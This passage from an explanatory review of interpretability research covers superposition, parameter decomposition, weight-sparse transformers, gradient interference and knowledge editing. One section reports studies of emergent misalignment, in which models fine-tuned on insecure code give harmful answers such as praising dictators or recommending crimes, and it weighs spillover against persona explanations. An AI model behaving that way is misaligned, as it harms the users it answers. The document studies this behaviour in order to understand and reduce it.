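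Measuring the loss for every connection is impractical in large models, since two layers with 10 million features each have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. The team tried four criteria that need less computation: the size of a weight, its average effect, its average effect weighted toward large targets, and how often it has an effect. These looked much more promising when judged by how much the selected weights reduced the loss in total than by how many useful weights they found, which suggests that the useful weights they missed were mostly unimportant. The team describes all these results as preliminary.

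In another toy model, two groups of features were never active together. Some of the virtual weights between the groups were very large and negative, which is consistent with the earlier finding that such features tend to point in opposite directions.

### Splitting the weights into components

To calculate virtual weights, one has to know the features first. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead, and writes each matrix as a sum of simple components:

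W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component is a rank-one matrix that reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, as b₁a₁ᵀ did in the example. There can be more components than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate circuits in superposition.

One can write a matrix as such a sum in countless ways. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a sum in which the model needs only a few components on any input. A second network estimates how important each component is at each position in a text, as a number g between 0 and 1. The training program then multiplies the component by

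m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates so that the model's output stays close to the original for any choice of r. It uses both random values of r and values that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible.

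Other terms in the objective keep the importances low and make the components add up to the original weights. A further penalty discourages components with several uses. It is larger for one component that matters on half of all inputs than it is in total for two that each matter on a quarter. A rank-one component can still have several uses. In Gibson's ping-pong network, for example, each group of eight circuits adds up to one rank-one matrix.

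The model's output has to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant components is removed, because a test that only removed them all at once would be easy to pass. One could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output on that example, and call all the others unimportant. With the others all removed, this lookup table would reproduce the model's behavior perfectly, but it would have no relation to how the model works. It fails when only some of the others are removed, because those still active disturb the output.

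Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left out the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 components, and the decomposition used about a quarter of them. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so the six matrices in a layer have a combined rank of at most 4,608.

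| Layer | Components in use | Average number that matter at one position | Maximum combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 4,608 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 4,608 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 4,608 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 4,608 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 18,432 |

On average, only about 2% of the components in use matter at any one position, so different inputs rely on different parts of the weights. Such sparse use could let many circuits share weights with little interference.

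Individual weights also contribute to many components. The second layer's value matrix, which determines what information its attention heads move, has 226 components in use. Each of its 589,824 weights is the sum of one entry from every component, plus a small remainder. The components also span attention heads. One query component and one key component make several heads in this layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the query component greatly reduced that attention.

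But the counts don't show that the model has more circuits than its matrices could keep separate. The number of components in use is only about half the matrices' combined rank. If the components' reading and writing directions were all perpendicular, a change of coordinates would separate them completely, just as it separates two features rotated by 45 degrees. A single matrix in the first or fourth layer could still have more than 768 components, since the components are spread unevenly. The decomposition could also be missing rarely used components.

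These loss measurements do not rule out missing components. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and using all the components together gives 2.72. Using only the components that the method marks as important at each position raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

In a harder test, the adversary searched for a single set of strengths for the unimportant components that would change the output as much as possible across a batch of 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of the components marked as unimportant can change the model's predictions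 far more than replacing them with a uniform guess would.

This failure is hard to interpret, because a correct decomposition of circuits in superposition could also fail. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each shift an output by 0.01, with random signs. Their combined shift is typically about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the circuits with negative shifts can raise it to about 5. Making the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch limits this effect, because interference differs from text to text. But the researchers don't know how much robustness to require.

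The number of components is more stable than the components themselves. When the researchers allowed between half and four times the original number of components, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted somewhat differently from the table). A sparse autoencoder, in contrast, tends to use more features when it has a larger dictionary. But when the researchers repeated the decomposition with new random seeds, the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained components. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, one can't treat the 9,972 components as a list of the model's circuits.

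### Training with almost every weight at zero

Another way to study shared weights is to train models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained this way on Python code. Training started with a dense model, in which any weight could be nonzero. After every step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and it gradually lowered the number it kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

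The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other small parts as possible while keeping the error low, fixing the activation of each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

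The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These two neurons and the circuit's two attention channels have 41 connections in total, so the other 32 belong to something else. In a circuit for nested lists, six channels have 283 connections, and the simplified circuit uses only a few of them. Circuits in sparse models therefore still share neurons and channels, even where they use different weights.

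Finding circuits by removing parts of a model can make them look smaller and more separate than they are. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short stories and again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. But the method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a phrase with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

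Some circuits for real tasks also behaved differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

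In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that the results arise because removing many parts at once leaves a lot of freedom to choose parts whose effects cancel in just the way the task requires. Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary for the same reason. Drori mostly set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the extraction method, and Drori doesn't count them against sparse training itself.

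### How many uses does one weight have?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of extracting circuits. They removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to write short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the token is a number" or "the token is a speech verb".

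To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. They then repeated the test on new text and counted only the weights whose rules passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
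| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training data. Single weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have one describable use as those in the dense model, as we would expect if the weights of dense models take part in many computations.

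But a weight without a reliable rule doesn't necessarily have several uses. It may have one use that is hard to describe, or an effect too small to measure. The dense models had very few weights whose removal changed the loss by 0.0001 or more, while in the sparse models about a quarter of such weights had a reliable rule. Weights in a dense model may also look mixed because a single computation uses a direction that doesn't line up with the coordinates, in which case the components of a decomposition would be better units to test. Most nonzero weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models, so sparsity doesn't reduce every weight to one simple use.

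### Does sharing pay?

Sparse models perform worse than dense ones of the same size. Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number of nonzero weights, with the total number of parameters fixed, made circuits smaller but raised the loss. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

Setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero removes most of the model's adjustable weights as well as most opportunities for sharing. The loss would probably rise even if the circuits in the dense model had never overlapped, so a higher loss doesn't show that dense models share weights because sharing is efficient.

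A fairer comparison keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed and changes the width. When the researchers did this, wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits, even though each neuron had fewer nonzero weights and so there was less opportunity for sharing. This fits the view that circuits share neurons because room is limited, and gives no sign that sharing is useful in itself.

Even this comparison changes more than the amount of sharing, because a wider model also has more possible positions for its nonzero weights. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the position of each takes about 11 bits, which the model can learn in addition to the weights' values. By Adler and Shavit's counting argument, this alone could let the wider model compute more features.

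The extra computation is even weaker evidence about sharing, since much of it comes from the hardware. Current chips multiply matrices in dense blocks, so multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 16 times as many operations per second as the more flexible units that could skip the zeros. Sparse training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

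On such hardware, leaving a weight at zero wastes computation that a dense model would use. This inefficiency supports the claim that filling a narrow layer with overlapping circuits gives a lower loss for the same amount of computation than spreading them over a much wider, mostly empty layer, but it doesn't show that circuits learn faster or generalize better because they share weights. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several shared nodes. They suggest that a little superposition may have a fundamental advantage, or that their models may have been too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of features in large sparse autoencoders.

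### What the methods assume

Virtual weights are only as reliable as the feature directions used to calculate them. If a dictionary splits one feature into several, or misses a feature, the connections will be wrong even if the test for interference weights is perfect.

Parameter decomposition assumes that the weights of different circuits add up. Olah and colleagues give a simple case in which they do not. Two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, whereas adding the weights of two separate doubling circuits would give 4, so the weights combine more like a maximum than a sum. The shared weight could be described as a single component with two uses, but this is less natural when the features overlap at other angles, because the circuits then share only part of their weights and need different values.

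The decomposition also assumes that each input needs few components. A commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. The method can find such circuits, since the query component for recent tokens matters at about 97% of positions. But its penalties favor components that matter rarely, so the small number of components it finds at each position is partly a result of the objective.

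Sparse models can help explain dense ones only if both learn similar circuits. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with a different feature had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has a direction that corresponds to the sparse feature, at least for quotation marks. But the sparse model was trained to match the dense one, and a sparse model trained on its own might learn different circuits.

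## How does a training step on one feature change the others?

When features overlap, a training step that strengthens one connection also changes others. In the earlier example of French text, code and legal text, suppose a step adds ηb₁a₁ᵀ to the weight matrix, where a₁ and b₁ are the directions of French text and French words and η is a small number. The connection from French text to French words grows by η. The connection from code to legal terms also grows, by η/4, although the step involved neither feature.

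Gradient descent builds weight matrices from many such additions. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) derives this for a simplified transformer with nearly perpendicular token directions, where the trained matrix is a weighted sum of products like b₁a₁ᵀ. Interference weights are the sum of the side effects of all these additions.

### Overlapping inputs and overlapping errors

Whether a side effect matters depends on what it does to the loss. Let two examples, A and B, have the gradients g_A and g_B. A step on A alone changes the weights by −ηg_A. If the step is small, the loss on B changes by about

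−η (g_A · g_B)

The step lowers B's loss if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing directions. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the decrease transfer and the increase interference. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the same approximation. Both papers use "interference" to mean a rise in the loss, but in work on superposition it usually means an unwanted effect on a readout.

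For a layer y = Wh, the dot product splits into two factors. Let h_A be the layer's input on example A, and let δ_A be the error signal, which lists how fast the loss rises with each entry of y. The gradient for W is the grid δ_A h_Aᵀ. Multiplying the matching entries of two such grids and adding the results gives

g_A · g_B = (h_A · h_B)(δ_A · δ_B)

The total for a whole network is the sum of these products over its layers, as *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. For text, the sum also runs over every pair of positions, one from each text, because the same weights are used at every position. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this calculation to compare many examples without storing their full gradients.

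A training step on A also moves the output for B, by an amount that depends on how much their inputs overlap. The step changes A's output by −ηδ_A(h_A · h_A) and B's by −ηδ_A(h_A · h_B). If both inputs have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.2, B's output moves a fifth as far as A's.

The error signals determine whether this helps. Suppose the layer has a single output that starts at 0 for both examples, the correct output for A is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With η = 0.5, a training step on A raises A's output to 0.5 and B's to 0.1.

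| Correct output for B | Product of the error signals | Predicted change in B's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.095 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.005 |
| −1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.105 |

If B's output was already correct, the formula predicts no change, but the step does a little harm, proportional to η², which is negligible for a single small step.

If the inputs are perpendicular, the step doesn't change B's output, whatever the errors are. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses this to preserve a network's performance on earlier tasks by restricting weight updates to directions perpendicular to those tasks' inputs.

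The effect can also vanish when the overlap is as large as possible. Suppose features A and B point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1, and a ReLU neuron in the next layer is active for A and inactive for B. The inactive neuron passes back no error signal for B. A small step on A makes the neuron's total input for B more negative, so its activation for B stays at zero.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise separates the similarity of two examples from the strength and direction of the push. In its experiments, the similarity stayed fairly stable during training while the push gradually changed. Two examples can therefore help each other at one stage and harm each other at another, even if their similarity stays much the same.

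Adam divides each entry of the update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so the formula must use the dot product of g_B with this rescaled update. The rescaling can make a large difference. Ding and colleagues retrained a model on random subsets of its data to estimate how much each example contributed to its performance. They did this with both plain gradient descent and Adam, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.06.

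A large gradient dot product is not evidence of superposition, either. An example usually activates several features, so h_A · h_B is a sum over all pairs made of one active feature from each example. If both examples are French texts, the feature for French contributes its squared length to this sum, even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. Superposition adds nonzero terms from pairs of different features.

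### Thousands of neighbors

In 1,000 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a step on one feature moves the output for another only about 3% as far as the output for the first. If the error signals are also random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the step changes the other feature's loss by about a thousandth as much as a step on that feature would.

But a layer can have many thousands of features. Suppose each training step concerns one feature and moves the output for that feature by a distance s. If steps on 10,000 other features each shift the output for B by about 0.03s in a random direction, the total shift is about √10,000 × 0.03s, or 3s, which is three times as far as one step on B would move it. If all the shifts pointed the same way, the total would be about 300s.

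Sparsity prevents less interference here than it does for activations, because weight changes persist. A step on A can alter the response to B even if the two never occur together. Under the assumptions above, a feature that appears once in 10,000 steps drifts by about 3s between appearances. In ordinary training, later steps on B counteract the drift, which also slows as the errors on other features shrink.

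Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, offers less protection against side effects on other features. Thousands of similar examples push the weights in much the same direction, so their side effects add up, and the dataset may contain no examples that would correct them.

### Emergent misalignment as gradient spillover

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

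Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the harmful behavior to gradient spillover, in which a training step aimed at one feature also strengthens or weakens others that overlap with it. They assume that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes a layer's activations h along the direction of an insecure-code feature:

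Δh ≈ α d_insecure

Here α is the size of the push. The readout of any other feature j then changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ α (dⱼ · d_insecure)

where dⱼ is that feature's direction. If feature j stands for toxic language and its direction is close to that of insecure code, fine-tuning strengthens it even though the training data contain no toxic language.

Minegishi and colleagues tested this on five open models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

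They used existing sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most correlated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text. For each pair of groups, they averaged the highest cosine similarities between features in one group and features in the other.

| Model | Similarity of secure code to toxic features | Similarity of insecure code to toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
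|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. In every model, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features were, and insecure code caused more misalignment than secure code. The secure-code figures are about what random directions would give. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. In that many dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 0.02, and the largest of 100 overlaps averages about 0.05.

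Similarity and misalignment also rise together across training topics in Gemma-2 2B. Incorrect health advice had a similarity of 0.254 and led to 297 misaligned answers, compared with 0.270 and 419 for careers advice and 0.280 and 347 for legal advice. All of these figures are well above those for insecure code.

Within the Gemma family, models with higher similarity give more misaligned answers, but across all five models the correlation between similarity and misaligned answers after training on insecure code is only about 0.03. Llama has by far the highest similarity, yet it gives fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Part of the reason may be that the dictionaries differ in size and design, which makes similarities hard to compare between model families.

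Fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers, more than insecure code produced in Llama, although the secure-code features were no closer to the toxic ones than expected by chance. Something other than spillover into these toxic features must therefore cause some of the misalignment. For instance, any fine-tuning might weaken what a small model learned in its safety training.

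Minegishi and colleagues also used the similarities to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half. In Gemma-2 9B, misaligned answers fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal.

The 57 remaining misaligned answers are close to the 56 that secure code alone produced, so the filter removed nearly all of the misalignment the insecure examples had added. The filter doesn't seem to have worked just by discarding every insecure example, because the model still predicted insecure code about as well as it did after random removal. The filter evidently picks out the harmful examples, but this result doesn't show why they are harmful. A language model that read the examples and rated how dangerous they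 were did almost as well, with 59 misaligned answers.

### Lack of room or related meaning?

The derivation starts from a change in activations, but training changes weights. According to the factorization, a training step on a coding example changes the activations for a new question only in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs. Training on code can therefore change the answer to "hey I feel bored" only if the inputs overlap as well as the output features. The inputs may well overlap, since all the prompts share a chat format, but the cosine similarity between insecure-code and toxic features measures only the output side.

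The derivation also leaves out the thresholds in the autoencoders, which set small feature activations to zero. With a similarity of 0.2, a push along the insecure-code direction raises the toxic readout a fifth as much as the insecure-code readout, which may not be enough to activate the toxic feature.

The overlap that causes spillover may have sources other than a shortage of dimensions. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that discussions of insecure code often occur together with toxic language in online forums, which would place the two kinds of feature near each other. The toy models show that training can put correlated features close together when a layer has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate. But features with related meanings may also be close because they share a component, such as "this is harmful", and a wider layer would not remove that overlap.

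The way the researchers selected features makes a common component more likely. To find the insecure-code features, they gave the model a piece of code, asked it to classify the code as insecure or secure, and recorded which features were active at the last token. Some of these features may represent the verdict that something is bad rather than anything specific to code. Automatic descriptions that mostly mention programming matters, such as file paths and user permissions, are evidence against this, but they cover only eight of the hundred features.

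Features in both groups would also raise the average, since a feature has a similarity of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also among the toxic ones and the rest were no closer than chance, the average would be about 0.21, which is the value for Gemma-2 2B.

In the Gemma family, the similarity between insecure-code and toxic features falls from 0.209 to 0.139 as the models become larger and wider. This is some evidence that the features overlap because smaller models lack room to separate them, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Minegishi and colleagues also describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They have not moved the features closer together or further apart to test whether misalignment changes as a result.

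### The persona account

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers a different explanation. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and may represent a malicious character as a feature. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens this feature, because strengthening it makes such outputs more likely and so lowers the loss. The character also behaves badly on other topics, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

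The disagreement is about why the harmful feature grows. If the cause is spillover, the feature does nothing to lower the loss and grows only because it overlaps with a feature that does. If the cause is a persona, the gradient strengthens the feature because it helps lower the loss on the training examples. One could test this by making the harmful direction perpendicular to the insecure-code features and repeating the fine-tuning. The harmful feature would then still grow if the cause is a persona, but not if it is spillover.

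Wang and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-4o by comparing the activity of 2.1 million dictionary features before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. One feature that became more active normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature affects behavior, but it doesn't help decide between the two accounts, since both predict that effect.

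The security-course experiment favors the persona account. The code is the same with and without the educational purpose, so features for insecure code should be active in both cases. The purpose gives the model a harmless explanation for why someone would write such code. Spillover could still account for part of the difference in results, because a request for insecure code makes the answer easier to predict, which leaves smaller error signals to learn from.

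A misaligned model also recovers quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They used correct health advice, and after 35 steps only 0.5% misalignment remained. A persona that affects every topic explains this easily. Spillover explains it only if features for good health advice point away from the toxic ones. Minegishi and colleagues recorded only the highest similarities, so their measurements can't show whether this is the case.

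Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured gradients in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf calculated the direction in weight space that makes misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code more likely relative to aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.019 with this direction, compared with about 0.000003 for a random step. The same code with an educational purpose pushed the model about 7% less in this direction.

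But a first step on ordinary chat had a similarity of 0.023, higher than that of a first step on insecure code. Gradient overlap at the start of training therefore doesn't identify which data lead to misalignment. Nadaf's runs also didn't reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code that needs explaining. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version.

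Nadaf also looked for a persona in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The activations differed along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

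Nadaf takes this as support for a persona that exists before fine-tuning. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. If the feature that fine-tuning targets never grows, its growth can't affect other features, so both accounts predict the result.

Another of Nadaf's experiments is harder to explain with the derivation by Minegishi and colleagues. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the gradients of the weights that write to them, without changing the activations. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Training must have activated the persona less directly than by pushing those weights along the persona directions, for example through changes in earlier layers that activate existing weights.

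*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that changed most during harmful fine-tuning. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay grew in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity shrank. This pattern fits a change of persona. The changes in the seemingly unrelated features could be spillover or a general effect of fine-tuning. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether each feature's change correlates with its overlap with the features active in the training data.

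The two mechanisms can also work together. A gradient may strengthen a persona because the persona helps to predict bad code, and this may in turn strengthen other features whose directions overlap with the persona's.

### Edited facts that change other facts

Knowledge editing tests spillover more directly, because researchers know exactly how they changed the weights. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat a weight matrix in an MLP block as a store of facts. The activations for a subject, such as a person's name, act as a key k. The matrix turns this key into a value v = Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. An edit changes W so that one key, k_e, produces a new value, v_e.

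Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated what this does to another fact with the key kⱼ. Its value changes by

p (v_e − Wk_e), where p = (k_eᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

The vector v_e − Wk_e is the intended change, and p is the overlap between the two keys. The matrix C, computed from many keys, reduces the weight of directions that keys commonly share. With p = 0.2, the other fact's value moves a fifth as far as the edited one, as in the earlier example of a gradient step.

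The side effects of repeated edits add up, and no further training corrects them. Hu and colleagues note that ROME and MEMIT severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. If the overlaps have random signs, the total disturbance should grow roughly as the square root of the number of edits, but a few large overlaps can do much more harm than many small ones.

Experiments confirm that overlap predicts the damage. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, applied five editing methods to three language models and measured how much the output changed for facts they had not edited. The rank correlation between this change and the cosine similarity of the two facts' activations was between 0.70 and 0.92. The similarity of the facts' gradients predicted the change less well, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.69. These figures may be somewhat higher than for randomly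 chosen facts, because the researchers selected pairs with a wide range of changes. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also found that edits mainly affect facts with similar representations, including facts about seemingly unrelated subjects.

The factorization may explain why activations predict better than gradients here. Baser and colleagues measured only the size of the change in B's output, which depends on the overlap of the inputs and on the change made for A. The gradient dot product also includes B's error signal, which determines whether the change helps or harms B but not how large it is.

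A training step that changes one fact should sometimes change related facts too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi: if he moves to another team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may also change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured how much an edit raised the probability of the correct new answers to such related questions. The increase correlated, at up to 0.85, with the similarity between the gradients for the edited fact and the related fact. They found no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left unchanged.

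Similar gradients can also cause an edit to change answers it should leave alone. After an edit to make models output "Syria" as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of the same answer in both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks.

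Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. They calculated p for pairs of 128 subjects in 11 language models and found that most values were close to zero but a few were very large. But each of these layers has thousands of neurons, enough for all 128 keys to be at right angles to each other. Overlap among the keys is therefore evidence of a lack of room only if the models store too many other facts to keep all the keys apart.

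The largest overlaps probably have a different cause, which is that the subjects' names end in the same token. In the first layer of GPT-J, p is 1.00 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, whose names both end in "ovsky", so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. It is also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which both end in ".1". These editing methods usually take a subject's key from its last token, and GPT-J's first MLP block processes each token before attention has added any context. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have the same key there, and adding neurons would not separate them. Hu and colleagues explain such pairs by their related meanings, but spelling is a simpler explanation.

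The smaller overlaps are more consistent with the idea that features overlap because the model lacks room for them. Within a model family, these overlaps generally clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. Other factors also affect overlap, since the Llama-2 models had more of it than some much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

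## Does overlap speed learning up or slow it down?

A training step on one feature can help or harm thousands of others, and the balance affects how fast the network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied overlap in a toy model and found that it made the loss fall much faster for part of training. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that learning in language models slows down early in training because the gradients of different examples cancel. Neither study examined overlap and cancellation together.

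### Learning features in order of frequency

Chen and colleagues train a network, called the student, to match the output of a fixed rule, called the teacher. Each input has 1,024 features. As in the model of Elhage and colleagues, a feature is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^a, so a larger a makes the frequencies fall more steeply. The teacher multiplies feature i by 1/i^b, so a larger b makes the rarer features matter less.

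Without overlap, the student in effect has one weight per feature. Each weight starts near 0 and has to reach 1/i^b. Its error shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. By time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the student has learned the features up to about number c, where c grows as t^(1/a), and has barely started on the rest. Nearly all of the loss comes from these unlearned features:

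sum over i > c of (1/i^a)(1/i^b)² ∝ c^−(a + 2b − 1) ∝ t^−(a + 2b − 1)/a

The first factor in the sum is the feature's frequency, and the second is the square of the missing output. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so training ten times as long lowers the loss by only 19%.

### Learning features in parallel

In the version with overlap, the student compresses the 1,024 features into K dimensions, using fixed random directions of length one. It trains a K by K matrix B and reads the outputs along the same directions:

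y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

For K between 128 and 512, the loss minus a fitted constant fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, regardless of a and b. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, this exponent of 1 is about eleven times the exponent without overlap. At t = 1,000, the student without overlap had learned about 400 features and left the others at their starting values, while the student with overlap was learning all 1,024 at similar rates.

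To see why, take an example in which only feature i is active, with value v, early in training when the outputs are still close to zero. If we leave out the ReLU and the bias, a gradient step adds

η · v² · (1/i^b) · wᵢwᵢᵀ

to B, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. This raises the response of any other feature j to its own input by an amount proportional to (wᵢ · wⱼ)². A square is never negative, so the step helps every feature that overlaps with feature i, whether the overlap is positive or negative. In the factorization of the gradient dot product from the previous section, the inputs and the error signals have the same overlap here, so their signs cancel.

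Each of these effects is small, since the squared overlap averages 1/K, but a rare feature receives many of them. With K = 512, a = 1.1 and b = 0, the rarest feature is active in about 1 of 11,400 examples, and steps on other features contribute about 22 times as much to its early growth as steps on the feature itself. The most common feature starts to grow about 90 times as fast as the rarest, compared with 2,048 times as fast without overlap. Chen and colleagues calculate that these differences disappear in a linear model with far more features than dimensions, where every part of B learns at the same rate.

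Polysemantic neurons alone would not cause this effect. If the student had 1,024 dimensions and its feature directions were only rotated away from the neurons, the products wᵢ · wⱼ for different features would all be zero, and the student would learn each feature at a rate independent of the others.

The benefit also depends on the task. The features in this model share weights for lack of room, but they speed up each other's learning because they all need nearly the same computation. Each feature's value has to be passed on with a positive weight. If half of the features had to come out with the opposite sign, a training step that improved one feature would make about half of the others worse. Features for French text and computer code may have much less in common.

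### Limits of the speedup

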